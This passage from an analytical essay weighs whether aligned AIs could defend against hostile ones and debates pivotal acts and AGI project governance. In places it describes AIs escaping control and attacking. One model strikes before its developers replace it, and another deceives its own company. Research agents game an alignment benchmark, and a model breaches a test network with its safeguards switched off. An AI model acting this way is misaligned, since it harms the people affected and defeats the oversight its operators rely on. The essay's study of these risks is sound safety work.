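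*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025) calls a version of this the "single domain theorem". If offence can win in one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, the entire defence fails. The paper still recommends many overlapping defences, which is consistent with the theorem if those defences are layers that an attacker must get through one after another, rather than separate fronts where one win is enough. An attacker facing five layers that each stop 80% of attempts succeeds about once in 3,000 tries (0.2^5) if the layers fail independently. Layers help the defender like this only if the attacker cannot go around them. The LessWrong commenter who compared AI safety to a nuclear power plant had layers in mind, while Tyre is thinking of fronts.

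A clever AI can also choose contests that favour intelligence over resources. If wealth decides every contest but one, the AI will enter that one and use its winnings to buy an advantage in the others. Tyre imagines a case in which every quick route to victory is closed. A hostile AI might then beat the stock market or develop better products, build up resources over months or years, and attack once it was materially stronger too. Defenders would have a better chance against this than against a sudden strike, because aligned AIs would be competing for the same profits, as Christiano expects, and people would have time to notice.

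In Tyre's account, the risk to the defender also accumulates as technology changes. Mounted knights displaced the phalanx, and longbows and firearms later made the knights vulnerable. Advanced AIs might bring about changes of this size every few months, and each one would carry a new risk. If each generation of technology had a 5% chance of including a cheap and decisive weapon, the chance of getting through thirty generations without one would be 0.95^30, or about 21%.

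This argument applies to prevention too. A ban with a 5% chance of collapsing in each period is no more likely to last thirty periods than a defence with the same chance of failing. Prevention has better long-run prospects than defence only if people use the time it gives them to make themselves safer.

#### Replies from history

One reader of Tyre's post objected that the selection argument implies Russia should have easily won in Ukraine, since it could choose among many ways of attacking, but it did not. The reader added that strongly offence-dominant weapons are rare and usually give an advantage in only one part of a war. For example, German submarines had a stranglehold on Allied shipping in the Atlantic during the First World War, but Germany still lost.

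The submarine example exposes a gap in Tyre's formula. A weapon can favor offence, and be cheap, without being able to settle the conflict. The condition needs another term, D(w), for a weapon that is decisive by itself or in combination with others the attacker has:

there is a weapon w for which (O(w) or I(w)) and (C(w) or Q(w)) and D(w).

Tyre was unsure what to make of the objection but suggested two explanations for the historical record. Aggressors usually want to take over a country or its wealth, so they hold back from destroying it. Russia could destroy Ukraine with nuclear weapons if that were its aim. Also, when one side has an overwhelming advantage, a conflict may end at once or never start, which would leave historians with mostly balanced conflicts to study.

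The point about aims is persuasive for Ukraine. It applies to AI if a hostile AI would rather get rid of people than rule or trade with them, and Tyre guesses that AIs would often fight to eliminate future competitors. The point about missing conflicts is harder to use, because almost any historical record would fit it. Nuclear weapons remain the one clear example of a decisive offensive technology, which suggests that few inventions are decisive in this way, but AI might produce centuries' worth of inventions in a few years.

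### Why aligned AGIs might fail as defenders

Even where a defence is technically possible, people might not let an AI carry it out. Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. The reasons include an imbalance between offence and defence, a shortage of resources, and people's lack of trust in the good AGIs.

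Trust matters because much of the defence would take place inside systems that other people own. An AGI protecting the power grid or a country's military networks would need deep access to them, and officials would be reckless to grant it to a system they did not understand, whereas a hostile AGI would not need permission. Otto and SammyDMartin similarly argue that a defensive AI has to obey the law, because its owners are liable for what it does, while a hostile AI can steal money, break into servers and copy itself freely.

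Human institutions would also slow down a defence, even if the AI could design it quickly. Scientists designed COVID-19 vaccines within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, but testing them took most of a year and getting them to most people took longer, so a faster designer would have saved very little time.

Byrnes sees few solutions and considers none of them likely. People could forcibly prevent anyone from creating AGI. They could build friendly AGIs that are not corrigible (they would not accept correction or shutdown by their operators) and let these fight the bad ones. Or they could build an enormous defence system after an AGI had already caused a catastrophe. The second option would avoid the risk that an AGI waiting for permission may act too late, but it is safe only if the developers have aligned the AGIs almost perfectly.

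Defenders also have advantages. Otto and SammyDMartin list legal access to money and staff, public credibility, and cooperation from the authorities. An aligned AI with a head start could use it to build up computing power, factories and detection systems, all within the law. It could watch for pathogens in one country without needing every other country to agree. These advantages would matter most if aligned AIs came first and their owners immediately used the head start for defence rather than for selling products.

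The first attack may also come from an AI that is not ready. Otto and SammyDMartin cite the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that a model expecting its developers to replace it within months may have to attack as soon as it has any chance of winning. Such an AI might be barely superhuman, or superhuman only at something like hacking, which would make it much easier to defeat. Its failure would warn everyone else. This makes a period of successful defence more plausible, but a later and stronger AI could still wait until it was ready.

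#### Obedient AGIs and first strikes

The arguments so far assume that the attacker is an AI that has escaped human control. Alignment researcher Seth Herd has argued that the danger remains even if every AGI does exactly what its owner says. Once many people own AGIs that can improve themselves, any owner could hide one, let it grow and use it to attack the other owners. If striking first usually wins, the most aggressive owner has an advantage over the most responsible one.

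This could push even peaceful owners into attacking. Suppose peace is worth 1 to an owner, suffering an attack is worth 0, and striking first is worth a. If p is the chance that somebody else is about to strike, waiting is worth 1 − p on average, so striking is better whenever a is greater than 1 − p. If war destroys a fifth of what peace would have brought the winner, a is 0.8, and striking is better once the chance of an attack exceeds 20%. With ten independent rivals, each only 3% likely to attack, that chance is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%.

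The result depends on a first strike succeeding. If the victim could survive and hit back, *a* would fall and the incentive would disappear, so Herd's argument depends on offence dominance, as Tyre's does. Herd regards AI-run defences as a stopgap that could gain months or years. He thinks the only strategies likely to work in the long run are to stop AGI from spreading or to have someone benevolent take control.

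*The Polarity Problem Draft* gives a more hopeful account of a world with many superintelligences. Humanity could survive there even if most attempts at alignment failed, as long as a critical mass of the AIs were aligned. People might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do. But they could also die as bystanders in a long war between AIs that neither side could win. Defence would therefore have to deter AIs from fighting, not just prevent any of them from winning.

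### What cyberattacks in 2026 show

Cybersecurity is the one domain where AIs already attack and defend on a large scale, and the attacks increased in 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software that lets AI agents search for and exploit weaknesses, usually with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. One such tool was reportedly used to breach the European Commission.

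The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting only known kinds of weakness. AI made them faster, cheaper and more thorough. They could find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection in minutes instead of years. The agency said standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

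Defenders were finding flaws faster as well. In the month to the start of November, developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws companies were finding.

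But tests of the strongest models are less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no deliberately planted way in. It followed many recommended security practices, and the NCSC reviewed its design.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts at the UK's hardest cyber test, without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished but took 42.6 hours and cost $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No model had completed an attack on AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2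 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so members of the public could not simply ask GPT-6.2 Astra to do the same. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. The missing security team matters more, because if AI attacks are noisy, people watching a real network might have caught the intruder during those 15 hours.

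The NCSC's finding and AISI's result are compatible because they concern different attackers. In the autumn of 2026, criminals mostly used models weaker than the best ones. If open models stay six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, criminals could have a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027. Good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks that the NCSC had seen by November 2026, but it might not stop criminals with a model that strong.

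Hacking with AI seems to meet some of the conditions for prevention. It is plainly cheap, and for now it seems to favor offence. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. The agency's blog post *One does not simply defend agentically* likewise warns that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. An attacker's agent can fail a thousand times with little consequence, while a defender's agent that shuts down the wrong machine may stop a hospital from operating. This is a small, current example of the trust problem that Byrnes describes.

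These attacks lack D(w). Organizations have lost money and secrets to them, but none has come close to settling a conflict, let alone threatening humanity. An organization that neglects its security usually harms mainly itself and its customers. An AI company is an exception, because if thieves could copy a dangerous model from the one company that had left a gap, good security at all the others would not help.

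### From software to other domains

Software is unusual in ways that favor the defender. A company can attack its own product with AI before criminals do, write a fix once, and send it to every customer almost immediately. AIs could in principle find most of the flaws in a program and leave attackers few to exploit.

Biology is probably harder to defend than software. People cannot update their bodies as they update programs. To keep anyone from creating a dangerous pathogen, governments would need to control every capable laboratory. After an outbreak, an AI could design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to produce it, distribute it and agree to take it. Even so, an attacker trying to kill everyone would probably have to combine several weapons, because people can isolate themselves and each further pathogen would have fewer easily reached people left to infect.

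A hostile AI might not need to build nuclear weapons to start a nuclear war. It could try to deceive early-warning systems, or bribe or threaten their operators, and so start a war with weapons that states already have. The high cost of building them would then offer no protection. Aligned AIs could help to secure these systems, but armed forces would be slow to give them access, and a single country that refused could leave everyone exposed.

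Nobody knows whether attack or defence would have the advantage with the microscopic machines in Yudkowsky's story, or even whether anyone could build them. Defending against them might require releasing other machines throughout the environment, and people might refuse to allow that even if an AI told them they had no alternative.

Success at defending software would be weak evidence that aligned AIs could defend the world, because other domains lack software's quick and easy repairs. Failure would be more worrying, because if defenders cannot keep up even where they can fix a flaw everywhere within days, they will probably do worse against a disease. This inference is not certain, since hacking also takes unusually few resources and attackers can try again as often as they like, whereas a biological attack takes materials, equipment and people.

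## Whether any proposed act would be enough

If aligned AIs cannot defend the world on every front, somebody may have to prevent hostile AIs from appearing. On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes the central problem of limited AI as finding a pivotal act such that an AI that does only that act is much safer to build. Most of the four main kinds of act that people have proposed would gain time or speed up research, and somebody would still have to solve alignment.

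| Act | What the AI must do | What must be aligned | Time it buys | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping rival hardware | Disable AI chips worldwide and prevent their replacement | A powerful AI acting in the open world | As long as enforcement lasts | Alignment, and control of the enforcer |
| Uploading researchers | Build brain scanners and very fast computers | The AI that builds them, and the uploads themselves | About 27 years of thinking per day, but none for anyone outside | Alignment, and rival projects |
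| Enhancing human intelligence | Perhaps nothing, or help with biology and implants | The enhanced people | None | Alignment, and rival projects |
| Using a limited AI for alignment research | Produce research that people can rely on | The research AI | None, but each year achieves more | Judging whether the answer is right |

### What extra time is worth

Suppose that researchers have a steady 5% chance each year of solving alignment, which means a rate of h = 0.05. The chance that they solve it within T years is then

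1 − exp(−hT).

They have a 9.5% chance with two years and a 63% chance with twenty. If the act that gains the time works only half the time, and failure leaves no second chance, these figures fall to 4.8% and 32%. A risky act that gains only two years is therefore no better for them than one quiet year without any act, which would give them a 4.9% chance.

The steady rate is a simplification. Researchers might instead be unable to tell whether their methods are sound and h is 0.1, or their whole approach is wrong and h is zero. If the two are equally likely, the average rate is still 0.05, and two years still give about a 9% chance. But twenty years give only 43%, and no amount of time can raise the chance above 50%.

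Stopping rival hardware increases T, while the other three acts mainly increase h. In this model, two years of research at ten times the old speed are as good as twenty years at the old speed.

### Stopping rival hardware

Melting every GPU in the world would not be pivotal if the act ended there. Factories would make new GPUs, and developers might switch to chips that the machines did not recognize. If the industry recovered in two years, that is all the time humanity would gain. To extend the delay to twenty years, the AI's operators would have to keep watching the world's factories and laboratories and intervene whenever somebody rebuilt. Some LessWrong readers have objected that any act of this kind that was actually pivotal would turn an AI company into a world government.

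This act also requires the strongest alignment, because the AI has to work safely in the open world for as long as the ban lasts. A negotiated halt would also provide more time, without needing such an AI, if governments could agree on one.

### Uploading researchers

Arbital's fifty uploaded researchers run at 10,000 times human speed, so they get about 27 years of work done in a day. If they had a 5% chance of solving alignment in each of those years, they would have a 75% chance of solving it within a day. The 5% rate is generous, because fifty people are not the whole field. But even at a tenth of that rate, they would have a 98% chance of solving it within a month.

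The speed applies only to their thinking. If an experiment takes a week on outside computers, the researchers experience a 192-year wait for the result. Uploading would therefore work best if people can solve alignment mostly by reasoning, and would lose much of its advantage if the solution depends on training large AIs and observing them.

The AI in Arbital's example cannot model human minds in any detail, but it can build molecular machines and a device that scans brains. It is still a powerful AI, since designing molecular machines is the same ability that makes Yudkowsky afraid of the GPU example. Computers that can run human minds at high speed can probably also run AIs that outperform people, so the danger may arrive before the uploads do. Arbital lists a detailed brain scan among the possible catastrophes, because somebody could use it to work out the brain's algorithms and build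 an unaligned AI from them.

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a proposal from the researcher known as davidad, and presents uploading as a third option besides slowing AI down and making alignment researchers more productive. Uploads are attractive because they start out as people, so they might come with a better guarantee of good values than a language model. But the guarantee weakens the longer an upload runs, since nobody knows what a person would be like after spending a thousand years in a computer with the same forty-nine colleagues.

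### Enhancing human intelligence

Enhancing people requires the least from AI, but the change would have to be large to count as pivotal. On Arbital, Yudkowsky excludes an expensive treatment that adds 5 IQ points and works unreliably on people who are already very smart. A widely used gene therapy that brought everyone up to the equivalent of an IQ of 120 would, he says, be a borderline case.

Enhancement also takes time and does not itself delay AI. Children with engineered genes would need about two decades to become researchers, so genetic engineering makes sense only if something else holds AI back in the meantime. Implants for adults might be quicker.

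*Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, argues for implants. People can observe their own minds, the author says, so they can notice when their values start to change and correct them. The implants should therefore improve introspection along with intelligence. The author would choose people with long records of helping others, and would enhance several at once so that no one becomes superintelligent alone.

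The author admits that they don't yet have a good answer about what sort of implant would do this, or tools for foreseeing the subtler ways an enhanced mind might go wrong. The post itself gives the discouraging example of a patient with an electrode in her brain who neglected all her obligations to keep pressing the button that stimulated it. A commenter added that kindness might not be enough, because a much smarter person could come to care more about new beings than about existing people. The commenter would rather pick people who have made great sacrifices to keep promises.

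### Using a limited AI for alignment research

This is the only one of the four acts that people can already try. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested it on ten faults of AI models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to two days. They searched the literature, proposed training methods, and tried them on small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. A method counted only if it left the model's general abilities largely intact.

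The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also improved results on tests that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of about six hours of work. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost only about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

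Chen and colleagues chose the ten faults partly because they all had ready-made tests. They used those tests and a monitor that read the code, and still caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by luck, and others built training data to imitate the test. No comparable test exists for the safety of a superintelligence, because nobody can release one to see what it does.

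Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated research could produce a convincing safety assessment that is catastrophically wrong, even if the research AIs are not trying to deceive anyone. In their scenario, each generation of AIs produces the evidence that the next generation is safe. Much of this work involves judgments that people make badly, such as what a test on a small model implies about a much stronger one. Developers train the AIs to produce work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss. Later experiments usually expose such mistakes in physics, but in alignment the first sign might be a misaligned AI that the developers have already deployed.

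The evidence may also be less independent than it looks. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each suggest the next AI is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If a scheming AI has a 50% chance of getting past each study and the studies are independent, it gets past all ten about one time in a thousand. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten share a false assumption that would let any schemer through, it gets past them all about one time in ten.

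These two papers are compatible, because AIs can speed up the parts of alignment research that have clear scores while the parts that need judgment stay slow. If each kind of work takes up half the total time and AI makes the half with clear scores instantaneous, the research as a whole goes only twice as fast. In the model above, that raises the chance of success within two years from 9.5% to 18%.

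### Time pressure inside the project

In *Shutting down all competing AI projects*, Cederborg argues that a project that has escaped outside competition may still fail to use the extra time well, because people inside the project can have their own reasons to hurry.

Cederborg assumes almost ideal conditions for the sake of argument. A group of people enhances itself in stages, giving each new version of the treatment to only a quarter of its members in case it has side effects. The group then builds a limited AI that uploads them all, removes every outside threat, gives them unlimited time and keeps them calm and sane. A majority can vote to launch a final AI that will shape the future, and can also take the vote away from members whom the treatment has harmed. The group already has a popular design for the final AI and plans to study it for a long time before launching it.

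Then the most recently enhanced members realize that the treatment has changed their values. If the others find out, these members will lose their votes, and the final AI may not protect things that only they care about. So they want to launch immediately. They are also the most advanced minds in the group and probably the most persuasive. They can truthfully say that waiting is dangerous, because the next treatment might produce someone who hides alien values.

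Whether a group launches its design or leaves control to others depends on how bad a failure would be. Suppose the group values a working design at 1 and an outcome that others control at 0.6, and the design has an 80% chance of working. If failure is worth 0, launching is worth 0.8 on average, so the group launches. If failure is worth −5, launching is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 on average, so the group would rather give up control.

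Cederborg thinks failure could be that bad or worse. A well-known proposal for the final AI's goal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. One version, Parliamentarian CEV, gives extra influence to people who value hurting others, and this flaw went unnoticed for years. The enhanced group might also miss such flaws, because building an AI that pursues a chosen goal takes different skills from seeing what is wrong with the goal. Engineers who can put a person on the moon may still be poor at predicting how the space program will affect society. Cederborg wants people to start looking for these flaws now, so that a group in a hurry would at least know about them.

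The story is elaborate, and a rule against launching anything for the first thousand years would prevent this version. But people could have the same incentive to hurry without uploads or secrets. In a second example, the limited AI answers to the general public, and a launch needs a two-thirds majority in a referendum. Supporters of one design have that majority today, but it shrinks every year, so they launch while they still can. A long minimum wait would help here too, but whoever designs the limited AI would have to impose it.

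### Whose values come afterwards

Soares agrees that nobody should settle the future in a hurry. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), he responds to people who ask whether a small group should have so much control. He proposes that whoever can end the acute risk period should do so without making lasting decisions about the future. They would then pass the question of what humanity should do to a process that lets people learn and change their minds. Soares writes that locking in today's values would be a tragedy, as it would have been if the Romans had locked in theirs.

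One commenter replied that no neutral process exists, because there are many ways to let values develop and people can only choose among them using the values they already have. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* similarly argues that a generation that grows up without war will value different things, so even giving humanity peace in which to reflect affects what it will conclude. Soares can accept this and keep most of his position, because choosing how people will decide leaves far more open than deciding for them.

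It is harder to say when the group could give up control. In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, Yudkowsky (2022) expects that people will barely be able to operate the first useful AGI safely, and that it could not defend itself against a true superintelligence. Its operators would therefore have to monitor every other AGI project closely and would hold a veto over everything that anyone did with AGI, including uploading and enhancement. Yudkowsky writes that the result could be worse than extinction if they decided that uploaded minds were not people. The first stage of Soares's plan could last until somebody solved alignment for much stronger systems, and the small group would keep its veto until then.

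The two-stage plan also assumes that a limited task is easier to align than humanity's values as a whole. Kosoy doubted this in a comment on Yudkowsky's document, arguing that what a given agent wants may have a fairly short mathematical description, whereas an instruction to do one task "without undesirable side effects" depends on the very complex meaning of "undesirable". Yudkowsky answered that reliably extracting human preferences would be much harder than training an AI to accept correction. Rob Bensinger of MIRI conceded that Kosoy might be right about the difficulty, but thought nobody could get something like coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) working within the few months or years available.

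### Whether a state would seize the project

The group might not keep its veto for long. A reader asked Yudkowsky whether the team that melted the world's GPUs would have a major government behind it. Without one, the reader expected the nearest authority to arrest the team and use the AGI for itself. Yudkowsky replied that machines able to find and melt GPUs could probably melt other things too, so the team could make credible threats. But he admitted he did not know how to solve the political problem, although it looked less impossible to him than alignment. The most realistic arrangement he could picture was an emergency pact between a company's leader and a small state such as Singapore. The reader thought larger states would be tempted to take the AGI from such a small one.

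A government could also step in before the act. If the plan needed new kinds of machines, the project would have to build factories, order parts and hire many people, which somebody would probably notice. An article in Lawfare warns that if superintelligence seems only three years away, national security officials can justify nearly anything, including nationalizing AI laboratories. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development.

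If officials seized the AGI after the act, the melted chips would not come back, but the seizure would undermine Soares's hopes for what comes next. He expects that anyone able to align an AGI well enough to end the danger is also likely to see why they should give up control, but officials who seize an AGI that somebody else aligned have not shown that ability.

### Six demands on a project

Yudkowsky wrote *Six Dimensions* in 2017, after an AI researcher asked him what a good AGI project would need. He described several levels of performance for each demand. To be adequate, a project would need:

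1. Trustworthy command. Everyone in charge, including the whole board, understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is. The board accepts that the technical leaders may stand ready to erase the AI in case it suddenly decides to publish it.
2. Research closure. Everyone agrees to keep discoveries secret, and staff learn only what they need to know.
3. Operational security. Major governments cannot steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort. The AGI runs in a guarded room on machines with no outside connection, and all staff pass checks like those for a government security clearance.
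4. Commitment to the common good. The leaders explicitly aim at something like CEV in the long run. In the short run, their priority is to avoid destroying or damaging humanity themselves.
5. Alignment mindset. The technical lead has a proven ability to invent deep new alignment measures, and has enough authority to make sure the work gets done. The project aims for the least capable AGI that could stop the next project from destroying the world.
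6. Resources. The project is two years ahead of everyone else.

The demands are strict because Yudkowsky expected a period of at least a year in which the project could not yet use its AGI safely, but anyone who removed the safeguards could destroy the world with it, so a leak then would probably be fatal. He considered alignment mindset the hardest demand, because people who lack it cannot easily recognize it in others. He believed that a new project would essentially have to trust him or Soares, or possibly Christiano, to judge who has it. Outsiders would find it hard to check their judgment.

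A project can have good intentions and still fall short. *carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard* recounts a conversation about which organizations were adequate to develop AGI. One person listed organizations that seemed trustworthy in general. The author asked whether the organization that makes LessWrong also counted, and the person said yes, though the author did not consider it a high-reliability organization. The resource requirement also looks far from met. The best open models trail the best public closed ones by three to seven months, so no company seems to have a two-year lead, at least with the models it has released.

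Suppose that a project has a 70% chance of satisfying each of the six demands, independently of the others. Its chance of satisfying all six is 0.7^6, or about 12%. Even if satisfying them all guaranteed twenty more years for research, the chance that the project succeeded and researchers then solved alignment would be about 7%. To have an even chance of satisfying all six, the project would need about an 89% chance on each.

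The demands are probably not independent. A leader who fully understood the danger might insist on secrecy, security and a strong technical lead. If the six demands were always either all met or all missed, the chance of meeting them all would be 70% instead of 12%.

But some of the demands conflict. Military-grade security goes beyond what Yudkowsky calls adequate, and he found it hard to see how a project could seek it without making things worse. He did not expect the organizations that can provide it to have trustworthy command or to serve the common good. If no project had both poor security and untrustworthy command, the chance of getting both right would be 40% instead of 49%, and the chance of meeting all six demands would fall to just under 10%. With enough such conflicts it could fall to zero, even if the chance of meeting each demand stayed at 70%.

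## How planning a unilateral act affects rivals, states and the project itself

Even a project that met all six of Yudkowsky's demands would have to prepare for years, during which companies and governments might guess what it intended. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Critch argues that a plan to shut down rivals by force does damage long before anyone carries it out. He counts some methods that injure nobody as force, such as hacking into competitors' computers to destroy their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, or flooding the media with AI-written campaigns to get them closed by legal means. He also includes demonstrating one of these powers and threatening to use it.

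### Costs that come before the act

The problems start with hiring, because the project needs people who accept, or at least tolerate, a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Critch expects such people to distrust neighboring institutions, which will then stop wanting to work with them.

Critch expects distrust inside the project too. A small team can keep up a feeling of "us against the world", but in a larger one people know each other less well, and some leave for other institutions. A new employee who voices an ordinary doubt may look like someone about to betray the plan. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he adds that the chief executive has reason to be nervous, because developers who are willing to break into other companies for the greater good might slip out with a thumb drive and use an AGI against their employer.

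People who change jobs also tell competitors about the plan. The competitors learn that the project is willing to invade their property, and they may fear for their physical safety, since an attack on hardware could go wrong and hurt people nearby. They also learn that the winner of the race will decide how everyone does alignment. Critch thinks this makes them more desperate to win and more willing to take risks.

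If the project builds AGI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves or shut the project down. They will also have waited years to make a difference, which will make it harder for them to conclude that the AI isn't ready.

Critch predicts these effects but does not describe a project that experienced them. He wrote that the successful companies, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, did not seem to have such plans, though he had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought AI companies should have them. Each effect is plausible, but nobody has measured how large they would be.

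### Who should hold the off switch

Critch accepts most of the argument for a decisive act. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first safe project lets others continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. He would change the second premise only by replacing "the first safe project" with "the world". But he denies that the first project must therefore attack the others, because it could enlist outsiders instead.

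He even wants humanity to be able to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet or an irresponsible country developing one unsafely. Devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse would do much less harm than explosives. But he objects to AI companies planning and building this capability. A company would probably use its AGI to design or carry out the attack, and the AGI might be deceiving it. The company would also be threatening the rivals whose caution it needs.

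This is a sensible distinction, because an emergency service that isn't in the race has no reason to attack a company merely for falling behind. But some of the fear remains, because whoever could disable the world's computers would hold enormous power, and governments would argue over who gave the order. Yudkowsky replied that humanity building such a capability sounded plainly impossible in the real world.

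### A two-company example

An example with invented numbers shows how a belief about a rival's plan can change a company's behavior. Two companies are competing to build the first AGI, and each can work carefully or fast. A careful winner has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a fast winner has a 30% chance. If both work at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one works fast, it has an 80% chance of winning.

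Winning without a catastrophe is worth 10 to a company, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. Coming second is worth 9 if the winner lets the loser carry on, but only 2 if the winner shuts it down by force. A company's average results are then:

| This company | Its rival | Winner lets loser carry on | Winner shuts loser down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 8.55 | 5.40 |
| Fast | Careful | 7.22 | 5.96 |
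| Careful | Fast | 6.84 | 2.92 |
| Fast | Fast | 6.65 | 4.20 |

For instance, a fast company that faces a careful rival and expects the winner to shut the loser down gets 0.8 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 2 = 5.96.

Whatever its rival does, each company does better by working carefully if the loser can carry on, but by working fast if the winner will shut the loser down. In the second case, both companies work fast and get 4.20 each, although they would have got 5.40 each if both had been careful. The chance of a catastrophe rises from 10% to 30% before either has shut the other down.

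Suspicion alone is enough to cause some of this. If a company thinks there is a chance q that its rival plans a shutdown, coming second is worth 9 − 7q on average. When q is between about 13% and 70%, each company does better to work the way it expects the other to work, whether fast or carefully. Above about 70%, working fast is better whatever the rival does.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) study a similar game between two countries, each of which chooses normal or accelerated development. They find that countries are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste, and that both can get stuck in a race that neither can safely quit on its own. A plan to shut down rivals increases the advantage of being first by making second place worse.

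The result depends heavily on rating a forced shutdown at 2. People who cared only about survival and trusted their rival to perform the act well might rate it at 9, and then the plan would change nothing. One commenter on Critch's post made roughly this assumption, arguing that good people should be equally happy for any other good person to perform the act and so have no need to race. Companies that disagree about which alignment methods work are unlikely to be equally happy for a rival to perform it.

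### Whether the costs settle the question

Another commenter doubted that pivotal-act plans matter much to the race, because companies have other reasons to hurry. The example partly supports this. If coming second were worth only 4 for ordinary commercial reasons, both companies would already be working fast, and a shutdown plan would not speed up either one. But the plan could make the race harder to stop, since companies are less likely to slow down together if one expects the other to attack.

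The same commenter argued that a company's attitude beforehand hardly matters, because once it has an aligned AGI, the AGI will advise it on whether to act. Competitors can foresee this, so on this view they should fear any company that might get AGI first, whatever it says about its intentions. A promise not to attack would be hard to believe. But planning to act would still affect whom the company hires and who is willing to work with it, and both would affect its chances of aligning the AGI.

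One commenter proposed, more moderately, that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but that a well-meaning team that happens to be able to perform one should do so. The commenter recognized that a team might act before it was sure of its AI, but asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be systematically biased in judging that risk.

Even if every team is honest, one may act by mistake. Suppose five teams each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that their AGI is safe enough. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one team is wrong is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. The most overconfident team acts first, and the others' better judgment does not help. Fear that another team is about to act would make the problem worse.

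Other critics complained that Critch lists the harms of planning a unilateral act without comparing such an act to the alternative. One argued that a unilateral act is several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than a joint act by the major governments, and that this difference outweighs everything else, even after subtracting the harm the plan does. Critch answered that people who consider only the act ignore the years of fear leading up to it.

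The critic is right that a comparison is necessary, but it has to include the harm to everyone else's chances. Extra racing does most damage in futures that would otherwise have gone well, so the more such futures someone thinks there are, the greater they will consider the harm. The two sides can therefore agree about every effect Critch describes and still disagree about whether to make the plan.

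#### Two meanings of "safer"

In his second post, Critch claims that it is safer for many institutions to bring about a change together than for one to do it alone. Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote in a comment that "safer" could mean either less likely to *cause* a bad outcome or less likely to be *followed by* one. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration blocked tests it had not approved. This reduced the harm that bad tests might cause, but the lack of testing did much more harm.

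In the same way, a project that renounces pivotal acts may be less likely to destroy the world itself but make it more likely that someone else will. Bensinger expects an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of a group working out how to build one, unless some pivotal act or process is completed first. He also expects careful projects to be slower than careless ones, so he considers any unnecessary step that delays them further close to suicidal.

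The distinction also counts against unilateral plans. If a project's intentions frighten its rivals into recklessness and one of them causes a catastrophe, the catastrophe follows from the project's plan even though the project did not cause it directly. Critch's racing argument is about this second, indirect meaning. Bensinger's reply succeeds only if delay is more dangerous than frightened rivals.

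Bensinger also objected to treating the whole idea as shameful. Even someone who thinks a pivotal act probably won't be needed might give a 10% chance that it will. If people have been afraid to discuss the idea, they would then have to invent a plan in a hurry. But scholars can compare possible acts without any AI company adopting one as its goal, and Critch's argument is mainly about companies, though he also objects to ambiguous jokes about melting chip factories because outsiders can't tell whether the speaker is serious.

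### From companies to states

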